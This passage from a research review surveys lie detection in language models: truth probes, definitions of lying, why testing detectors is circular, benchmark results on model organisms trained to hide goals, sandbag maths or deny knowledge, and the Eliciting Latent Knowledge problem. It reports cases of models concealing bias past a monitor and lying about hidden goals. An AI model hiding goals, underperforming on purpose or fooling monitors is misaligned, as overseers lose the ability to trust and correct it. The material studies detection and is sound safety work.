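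Negation is therefore a less serious objection than it seemed in 2023, but harder judgements remain a problem. In the Llama model, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model represented the information, but in a different direction. The truth direction also became almost perpendicular to the old one when Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a simple statement was correct, instead of just presenting it. All four models they tested are small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

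Truth probes transfer better across subjects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers also found directions that worked for only one kind, and concluded that general and specialised truth directions coexist. But when they shifted the model's activations along these directions, the specialised ones made the model more confident in correct answers. The general direction, which best meets the uniformity criterion, made it slightly worse and so did badly on the use criterion.

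A direction found in one model cannot be used directly in another, because their activations are different lists of numbers, but researchers can compare how each model's directions are arranged. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured separate truth directions for different categories of fact in fourteen small models. The arrangements were similar in every pair of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement noise. A method that finds a direction in one model does not always work as well in another. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that marks whether a model knows an answer. The direction separated false claims of ignorance from identically worded true ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth.

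### Truth, or something that goes along with it

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may be tracking something that coincides with truth in the test set, such as common opinion. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot rule this out, because all their statements are uncontroversial. Adding common myths would help distinguish truth from what most people say, but not from what experts accept. Researchers would also need statements that experts get wrong, labelled by someone who knows the experts are wrong. Past expert mistakes are of little help, because the model's training data usually includes the corrections.

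The truth direction may also track the beliefs of whoever is speaking in the text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why next-word training would produce such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can tell them apart predicts the following text better. In a one-layer transformer built to test the idea, the network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If large models acquire their truth directions this way, those directions may partly reflect how reliable a writer is.

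Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a program predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs may be coherent. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested did not reliably flag the resulting falsehoods.

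A third possibility is that the direction tracks what training rewarded. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, a form of flattery that people often rate highly. If a truth direction marked the model's original view, it should have singled out the changed answers. Probes trained on other kinds of truth did so with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter model before its later training, but only 0.62 in the finished chat model. Later training evidently changed how the model's internal states in these cases relate to those for other kinds of truth, which is consistent with the direction tracking what was rewarded.

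But a change in the model's belief could also explain the result. A user who claims a doctorate in mathematics and states an answer has given the model some evidence. If that evidence changed its belief, its new answer was honest. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the same difficulty in economics, where people who seem to be swayed by the framing of a question may be drawing reasonable conclusions from how the experimenter worded it.

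Researchers can test each of these rivals by finding cases where it differs from truth, then intervening on the model to see which of the two it uses. No finite set of cases rules out every alternative, though the same is true of judging what another person believes. In practice, the more serious limitation is that the evidence for truth directions is strongest for simple, settled facts, where people need them least, and much weaker for long calculations, disputed questions and answers given under social pressure.

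### No beliefs, many beliefs, or the best explanation

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models because the models have none. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Shanahan argues that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, and cannot tell truth from falsehood. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its methods. An investor who cares only about profit may still need beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text.

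This reply defeats the argument from next-word prediction, but it does not show that models have beliefs. In some situations, a system gains nothing by tracking the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. The Othello experiments are evidence that predicting sequences can at least produce states that represent something beyond the sequence.

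Another view is that a model has many sets of beliefs, each tied to a context or a character. This fits the finding that truth directions change with the prompt. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which a premise placed before a statement shifted a probe's verdict on it. Some such shifts are reasonable, since anyone who learns that it rained all night should become more confident that the grass is wet. But an instruction to play a flat-Earther is no evidence about the Earth's shape. If it changes the model's internal verdict as well as its words, that favours the view that the character, rather than the model, has the belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* leaves open how stable a model's beliefs must be over a conversation.

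*AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Suppose a model tells an engineer that the footbridge is safe, but routes every heavy truck around it when planning deliveries. The best explanation may be that the model believes the bridge is unsafe and has some reason to say otherwise. On Dennett's account, the engineer can attribute that belief to the model without probing it for an internal mark of truth, and the failure of every truth direction would not count against the belief.

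*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* accepts that belief does not generally require such an internal mark, but argues that a language model's behaviour provides too little evidence of what it believes. Researchers can discover what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. This objection is weaker for models that act as agents, because they do more than answer questions. Even so, Dennett's method can check honesty only by comparing some of a model's behaviour with the rest. If the model routed trucks over the bridge whenever anyone was watching, observers would attribute the wrong belief to it.

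Chalmers draws on an older project that allows more evidence. In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter starting from nothing could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, while Lewis's could use all the physical facts. Researchers studying a language model are close to the position of Lewis's interpreter, since they can record every activation.

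Chalmers also avoids part of the dispute over whether a model has a mind by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes", which cover any state that represents things as being a certain way or sets a goal. A thermostat has them in a minimal form when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. On this approach, people can ask whether a model's internal state is accurate, and whether its statements match that state, without first settling whether "belief" is the right word.

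His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the most relevant things that a system takes to be true, aims at or supposes. A reliable truth direction would supply only part of this record. Researchers could choose a sentence, feed it to the model and use the direction to judge whether the model treats it as true. A log would also require a way to find the propositions the model was using that nobody had thought to ask about.

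## Telling a lie from an error, a role or a reflex

A model can give a false answer without lying. It may be mistaken, speaking for a character in a story, or giving an answer that training attached to some cue in the question. A lie detector has to tell these cases from lies, and so do the people testing it, because they need examples they already know to be lies.

### What counts as a lie

Researchers use the word "lie" more broadly than most people do. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) apply it to any false statement that the model believes to be false, even if the model doesn't mean to deceive anyone. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call a response a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts at least one thing that the model believes to be false. Their definition includes assertions that happen to be true, such as the lucky lie about the footbridge.

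Deception requires an aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model can do that with true statements, and it can state a knowing falsehood without doing it. Suppose an engineer asks a model about a footbridge that is in fact cracked:

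| Case | What happens | Does the model believe its statement is false? | Does it try to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | It relies on a report from before the crack and says "safe" | no | no |
| Changed belief | The prompt wrongly says that workers have repaired the crack, and the model accepts this | no | no |
| Conditioned response | Training has attached "safe" to any message signed "Alice" | perhaps not | no |
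| Role-play | The engineer asks for a scene with a corrupt inspector, who says "safe" | yes, if the line counts as a statement | no |
| Misleading truth | It says that nobody has reported a crack, knowing that nobody has looked | no | yes |
| Lie meant to deceive | It knows about the crack but says "safe" to keep a project on schedule | yes | yes |

Most lie detectors test for statements the speaker knows are false, so they would miss the true but misleading statement. It is unclear whether they should flag the corrupt inspector's line, since a line of fiction is arguably not a claim about the world.

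### Stick insects, opossums and poker players

To judge whether a model is trying to deceive anyone, Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986 for animals. The lowest level is passive deception, such as a stick insect involuntarily misleading predators with the shape of its body. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but by instinct or habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog that has learned that whining gets it into the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. Tactical deception depends on what someone else will think. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent think the player's hand is strong, and would play differently against an opponent who reacted differently.

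One way to tell a habit from a deliberate tactic is to change what the audience believes. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by rewriting the prompt so that a lie would no longer work and checking whether the model still tells it.

The answer is often unclear without such a test. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned to conceal the bias or just acquired a habit of describing some applicants more harshly.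 Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

Habits and plans to deceive may have nothing in common inside the network, so a detector that works perfectly on one could miss the other entirely. Developers need detectors more for plans, because a model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever someone is measuring it. They can usually measure habits from behaviour and train them away.

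### Playing a part and changing one's mind

Developers train chat models to be honest, so researchers who want examples of lying usually have to provoke it, often with a fictional scenario. The MASK benchmark counts an answer as a lie when it contradicts what the model says without pressure. One item casts the model as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts was most likely to have, it often answered "AI safety researcher." They doubt it believed the scenario, though they admit that asking about realism may have prompted the suspicion. Some of the answers that MASK counts as lies may therefore be fiction.

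A wrong answer can also be a clumsy refusal. In a test from an early version of another benchmark, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it did so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

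Prompts can change a model's beliefs as well. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when shown convincing evidence or given prompts similar to those used to break safety rules. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini believed the plain statement that it was Qwen, its claim was an honest mistake, although anyone comparing the claim with its usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

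### Three tests for belief

A definition of lying is of little use without some way to establish belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a claim if it passes any one of three tests:

1. **Evidence in the context.** The conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool. If a sensor reading in the conversation shows a crack, the model believes that the bridge has a crack.
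2. **Neutral questioning.** Something in the prompt presses the model to deny the claim, but the model very probably asserts it once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
3. **Training.** The model predicts some body of training text well, and could do so only if it had absorbed the claim as true.

These tests are easier to apply than the philosophers' criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, but they show less. In the first test, a model might treat the sensor reading as part of a story. In the second, the pressure that researchers remove may have changed the model's belief rather than whether it reports that belief, as the Qwen instruction seems to have done. The third requires showing that nothing less than the belief would have been enough, but habits can explain much good prediction.

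Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood "contextual" if the first test establishes the belief, because anyone reading the conversation can see the contradiction. The rest are "introspective", and spotting them requires knowledge of the model itself. For example, when a model denies having a hidden goal, the words of the denial are the same whether or not it has one.

### Why testing a lie detector is circular

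Introspective lies are where people most need a detector, and they are also the hardest to use in testing one. Cooney and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both describe the difficulty, which amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. To measure how many lies a detector catches, researchers need statements that they already know to be lies.
2. A statement is a lie only if the model believes it to be false, so researchers need to know what the model believes when it makes the statement.
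3. A lying model states the opposite of what it believes, so they cannot take the belief from the statement.
4. Any method that establishes the belief in spite of the statement is itself a lie detector.

Researchers can therefore test a lie detector only on lies that some other method can already detect. Testing is still possible because the other method may use information that the detector lacks. For example, if researchers put the sensor reading in the prompt themselves, they have good evidence of what the model believes and can check whether a probe gives the same result from the activations alone.

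A test set contains no lies from a model that conceals its belief from every available method, so it can't show whether a new method would catch them. Those are the lies that worry people most. Similarly, testing a new smoke alarm only on fires that the old alarm detected doesn't show whether it would detect the fires the old one missed.

How much this matters depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a lie detector can be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying. Testers then need to show only that the model behaves badly, which they can do without knowing what it believes. The strong hope is that a detector would support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Such evidence could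 be more useful than a single bad action, which might be a mistake that will never recur. But the strong hope requires verifying what the model believes, so the circularity argument applies to it in full.

### Ways out of the circle

Smith and colleagues consider setting intent aside and looking only for statements a model knows to be false. These are easier to provoke than lies meant to deceive, and they include all such lies. Researchers would not have to establish the model's aims, but they would still have to establish its beliefs.

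The model's chain of thought can sometimes show what it believes. If a model writes that it knows the user is a woman and should deny knowing it, researchers can label its denial a lie with little doubt. But if they identify lies only this way, every lie in the test set will be one the model has written about. A detector could score well by picking up traces of that writing, and any lie the model never spelled out would be labelled an honest answer.

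Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on documents that treat a claim as true. This sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, so they still have to check whether the model believes it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw) and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. The team that trained one family to underperform wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

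A better check uses a belief that affects the model's other behaviour. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending, although the request said nothing about gender. This is good evidence that the belief affects more than the denials the model was trained to give. But the model may hold the belief while translating and not while answering a direct question.

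Lies that turn up in real use, particularly when a model's actions contradict its words, avoid some of the artificiality but have more rival explanations. A detector developed on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, since simple training often carries over in machine learning. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they object that nobody could tell whether it had happened without confirmed examples of strategic deception.

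### Early success and its limits

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the probe that later studies use as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Researchers take a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and feed it to a model as if the model had said it, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. A linear probe then learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe sees only "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false. Because the words are the same in both versions, the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction.

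Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match that figure on a set of role-playing scenarios only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the method as described averages the scores over each response first. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. The correction does not affect the probe's AUROC.

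Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models produced, was a harder test. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes of this kind had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of its seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model that has been shown to know the answer to a hazardous question denies knowing it. On that dataset, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually gave honest answers higher scores for lying than it gave the lies.

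In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in another model. Five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on these denials, but a probe trained on examples from the same dataset scored about 0.95, so the activations did contain the information. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways.

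At least for Llama, a simpler explanation is that the probe scores denials of knowledge as less likely to be lies. Such denials made up 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, but only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Labeling every denial of knowledge a lie, and every other answer honest, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that did the reverse would have an AUROC of about 0.08, even if it did not respond to lying at all.

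Al Zami and colleagues found that wording misleads detectors in the other direction too. They had models play characters who either falsely deny knowing things or are honest about what they know, and built a detector from the difference in activations. It flagged 88% of Llama's lies in this dataset, but also 95% of its honest denials, and none of its honest claims to know the answer. On lies and honest denials with the same wording, it did no better than the best random directions. Across the benchmark, with the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of any model's lies.

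### From instructed lies to trained ones

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues compared two ways of making a model lie. For the instructed lies, they gave 31 models trivia questions that each could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. For the trained lies, they made 13 model organisms of seven types from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some secretly assumed the user's gender, some invented citations, and some did badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages. All denied their hidden behaviour when asked.

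To make these organisms, the researchers described the behaviour in a prompt, collected and edited the model's responses, and trained the model on them without the prompt. They kept a lie for testing only if the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. On new tasks where gender mattered indirectly, such as the French translation, the gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

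Besides Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, Cooney and colleagues tested a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activation at the moment when the model answers yes or no to that question. A third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the replies. The median results were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
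|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Another language model that judged the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained lies. Part of its advantage came from the test's design, because the researchers had excluded every lie that the chain of thought did not reveal.

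The older probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, yet it ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four. Much of its failure came from its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat answers and did not suit these models. The Did-You-Lie probe lost accuracy because of the training itself. Its balanced accuracy was 85% when the researchers instead gave the gender secret in a prompt to models without that training.

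All four detectors worked better on instructed lies from more capable models. That is encouraging, but instructed lies are easier to detect than trained ones, and nobody has run the same comparison on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues concluded that the strong hope was far beyond current methods but the weak hope was still plausible.

### The same denial, true and false

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results. They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, all labelled for contextual falsehoods. These labels depend only on whether, judging from the conversation alone, the model contradicted something it had reason to believe. Their most powerful probe, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange, whereas a standard linear probe reads one. They then tested whether the axial probe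 could find introspective lies.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and to deny doing so. A second model without this goal made the same denial truthfully. With the reasoning removed, a reader could not have told from the transcripts which model was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

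This comparison holds the words fixed but not the model, so the probe might have been responding to some other difference between the two networks. A further test on a single network makes that less likely. The Bird Labs model has its hidden goal only when a line in its instructions says that the user is a business customer, and it behaves normally when the line says that the user is on the free tier. When the researchers compared its denials of the Bird Labs goal with its denials of goals it never had, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 for business customers and 0.745 for free users. At the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to business customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, which were not lies. But 0.745 is well above chance, so the topic of the question also seems to affect the score.

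If the free-tier character does not believe it has a hidden goal, its denial is honest, and an auditor who questioned only that character would find nothing wrong.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also provoked lies with leaked exam answers. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that often changed its answer. The probe had to judge the claim that the model would have given the same answer without the hint. This avoids the problem of changed belief, because the claim is false even if the hint persuaded the model. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe was close to perfect.

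The Bird Labs result is the best of the eight model organisms, however. Across all eight, the axial probe's median AUROC was 0.91, and at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers it caught a median of 40% of the lies. A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how strongly it favoured "No" over "Yes". The median AUROC was again 0.91, and the method caught 39% of the lies. These models may therefore be poor at hiding their lies. Smith and colleagues had warned that models trained to lie are often not very determined to do so, and a model that hid its lies better might defeat both methods.

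### The model that hid its mathematics

The axial probe failed most clearly on the model organism that underperforms in maths. Its AUROC was only 0.63, and it caught 13 of 282 lies at the 2% threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe was mostly right, because the model did not really believe in its hidden behaviour when asked about it with no prior context. They point out that its reasoning contains phrases like "I am trained to underperform", whereas the gender models reason that they "know" the user's gender. When they had the model answer a maths question in its usual deceptive way before asking about the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

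This is the circularity argument in practice. The label "lie" came from one method of finding beliefs, the chain of thought, and the probe's result conflicted with it. If researchers may conclude that the label is wrong whenever a good detector's result conflicts with it, no result can count against the detector. Some independent evidence comes from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also did worst on this case of the eight, catching only 6% of the lies. But its AUROC was 0.80, and the model's own leaning towards "No" scored 0.72. The activations evidently held information about these lies that the probe did not use, so a missing belief can only be part of the explanation.

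### Why the two studies disagree

The gap between 65% and 0.995 is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a balanced accuracy and the second an AUROC. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.75 in the earlier study. The 0.995 also comes from the Bird Labs model, which Cooney and colleagues did not test.

On the seven types of organism that both studies used, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe, a lead of 0.19. (This figure differs from the 0.91 above because they left the written reasoning in the transcript and used different honest answers for this comparison.) The type of probe explains much of the lead. When they trained simple linear probes on their own data, one layer at a time, the medians for the four deeper layers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. The simpler design accounts for 0.09 of the lead at the best of these layers and all of it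 at the worst.

The remaining difference, at most about 0.11, could come from the training data, the choice of questions, or the choice of honest answers for comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues have not separated these causes. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on answers about which country a famous city is in, a far narrower set of lies than the later study's 28 sources. A large probe may also need a large dataset to benefit from its extra capacity.

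The axial probe's advantage also varied with the type of lie. It led by about 0.17 on the organisms with hidden agendas, such as promoting animal welfare, and by 0.12 on the gender models, but trailed by about 0.04 on the maths model.

### Whether one detector can catch every lie

A lie detector can generalise only if different lies share something it can measure. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogating people, which works, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be under stress. Language models may have no shared sign of lying. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any internal state that represents this tactic, because it finds each move by a separate search. Lies could similarly form a pattern in a model's behaviour without a common cause inside it.

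Natarajan and colleagues argue for separate detectors for different types of lie. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with dozens of pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and tested them on ten datasets of lies. The average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative, and 0.797 with the best probe for each dataset. On one set of MASK questions, instructions about lying under pressure improved the score from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results, which would have raised the average even if the differences were partly luck. Their tests on artificial data suggest that some of the gain remains when people know the type of lie in advance.

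Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer evidence that different lies have something in common. They trained a probe on role-played deception in a small Llama model and tested it on false reports about insider trading, where its AUROC was 0.706. Restricting the probe to about 15 of the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most raised the AUROC to roughly 0.93. On deliberate underperformance, the same approach raised it from 0.606 to about 0.83. The unrestricted probe had relied on features peculiar to the role-plays. Finding the best directions required labelled examples of the new kind of lie. When a language model chose directions from written descriptions instead, the scores were 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on underperformance.

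More varied training data does not always help. When Moustafa and colleagues mixed fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in a sample of 1,000 examples, the mixture was not the best training set for any of their four test sets. Hollinsworth and colleagues' far larger collection gives better evidence for a general detector, since probes trained only on contextual falsehoods also found lies about hidden goals and leaked answers. But they had to fit a separate probe to each model organism, so only the training recipe carried over between them.

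A general detector of this quality is already useful for the weak hope, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence that a model is honest. Suppose an auditor thinks a model's denial is equally likely to be honest or a lie, and uses a detector that catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers. An alarm raises the probability of a lie from 50% to about 95%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 38%. Asking more questions would help if the detector's misses were independent, but the maths model shows that they can cluster. Someone who asked that model the same question in 282 ways would have seen almost no alarms.

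## Training a model to report what it knows

A lie detector assesses a statement after the model has made it. Developers could instead try to train a model to say what it internally takes to be true, even on questions whose answers nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model has but does not reveal in its output.

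### The diamond in the vault

A vault protects a diamond with so many locks, traps and sensors that nobody could operate them by hand, so an AI system does it. The system contains a network called the predictor. Given recent camera footage and a possible plan, the predictor predicts the video the camera will record if the system follows the plan. The system tries many plans on the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

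People often can't follow the plan itself, so a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and then feeds the camera a recording looks as good to them as one that keeps the thief out. But the predictor could hardly forecast a perfect picture of a missing diamond unless it had inferred that someone would tamper with the camera, and in that sense it "knows" the diamond is gone. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep outwitting the system that is supposed to protect them.

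"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers are honest, people can reject a plan that lets the diamond be stolen, even if they don't understand how the theft works.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to collect situations that people fully understand and adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. This could produce at least two very different reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's internal states about the diamond and puts them into words. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

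Suppose the question is always whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the first four situations below form the training set.

| Situation | Camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief falls through a trapdoor | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no | no |
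| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | a crooked photograph | no | no | no |
| A thief swaps the camera feed for a perfect recording and takes the diamond | the diamond | yes | no | yes |

Training changes a reporter only when its answer differs from people's. In the first four situations people can tell what happened, so their beliefs, the predictor's internal states and the facts all agree. Both reporters get every answer right, so they score the same. Training on ten thousand more nights of the same kinds, or on more examples of clumsy tampering, would not distinguish them.

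The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers in the last situation, but people answer it wrongly. If the trainers included it, the direct translator would lose a mark for its correct answer and the human simulator would keep its perfect score. Christiano and colleagues think trainers could make such mistakes very rare, for instance by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong. The two would still tie in the other four rows. If training produces the human simulator, questioning it won't protect people from a plan that fools them, because it will give the answer they already believe.

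Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if the system itself considers it the most probable one:

*P(this answer | what the system observes) ≥ P(any other answer | what the system observes)*

The probabilities come from the system's own model of the world, which may be wrong. If the evaluator who scores the answers makes mistakes during training that are regular enough to learn, every system that scores as well as possible simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that does this, provided that the training method does not favor any of the systems that score equally well.

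The theorem shows that rewarding behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often this approach would fail. Real training finds some solutions more easily than others, and it might happen to favour the direct translator. Many proposed methods try to make sure that it does.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder suggests a way to train the reporter. The breaker defeats the proposal by describing one predictor that could plausibly exist, and a dishonest reporter that would score at least as well as the honest one. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

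**Helping the human judge.** Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 misses it, so a reporter that simulates this observer is penalized for a wrong answer. But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100. This reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

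AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, perhaps by debating each other in front of a judge. Even if the assistants are honest, Christiano and colleagues see a problem with the resources this would take, because training can find patterns that predict the world well without producing an explanation of them. They compare a better version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the second takes far more resources to train, people will understand less than the predictor does, and the reporter can simulate people with whatever understanding they had the resources to gain.

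*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a more recent method, in which developers train a language model on evaluators ranging from poor to good and tell it which standard applies. When they use the model, they ask it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in 2022. Suppose evaluators are numbered from worst to best, and the best one in training is number 20. No training example shows what number 1,000 would say, so a model asked to meet that standard may simulate someone only a little more careful than number 20. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, because the training data doesn't settle the question.

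**Penalising complex or slow reporters.** A penalty on complexity may stop favouring the direct translator once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator must contain a model of how people think, which stays the same size as the predictor grows. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's states to human concepts, but that dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose the human simulator needs a million parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the dictionary needs one for every thousand in the predictor. Once the predictor has more than a billion parameters, the penalty favours the human simulator.

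Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the human simulator must work out an answer from the video, while the translator can reuse computation that the predictor has already done. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for a person, because the simulator needs a fixed amount of time to answer them, while the translator may need more as the predictor gets larger. Harder questions help only if they slow the simulator down and the translator can still answer them. For example, neither might be able to answer a question about an encrypted message.

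Trainers could also penalise a reporter for reading the late stages of the predictor's calculation, where the finished video appears. This can fail if a thief takes control of the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. From then on, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever happens, but the predictor has not yet calculated whether the theft takes place. The reporter can then reduce its penalty by answering "safe" as soon as the calculation shows that people will believe it.

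**Demanding consistency.** In a hypothetical series of thefts, a screen showing the diamond rises in front of the camera, faster each time, until it rises between two frames and the camera misses the theft. The direct translator's answer is "gone" every time. The human simulator's answer changes at the first theft the camera misses, although the events are almost the same. Trainers could penalise this change if they could tell which events are almost the same. Similar activations are not a reliable sign, because a predictor might store its conclusions in a form like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

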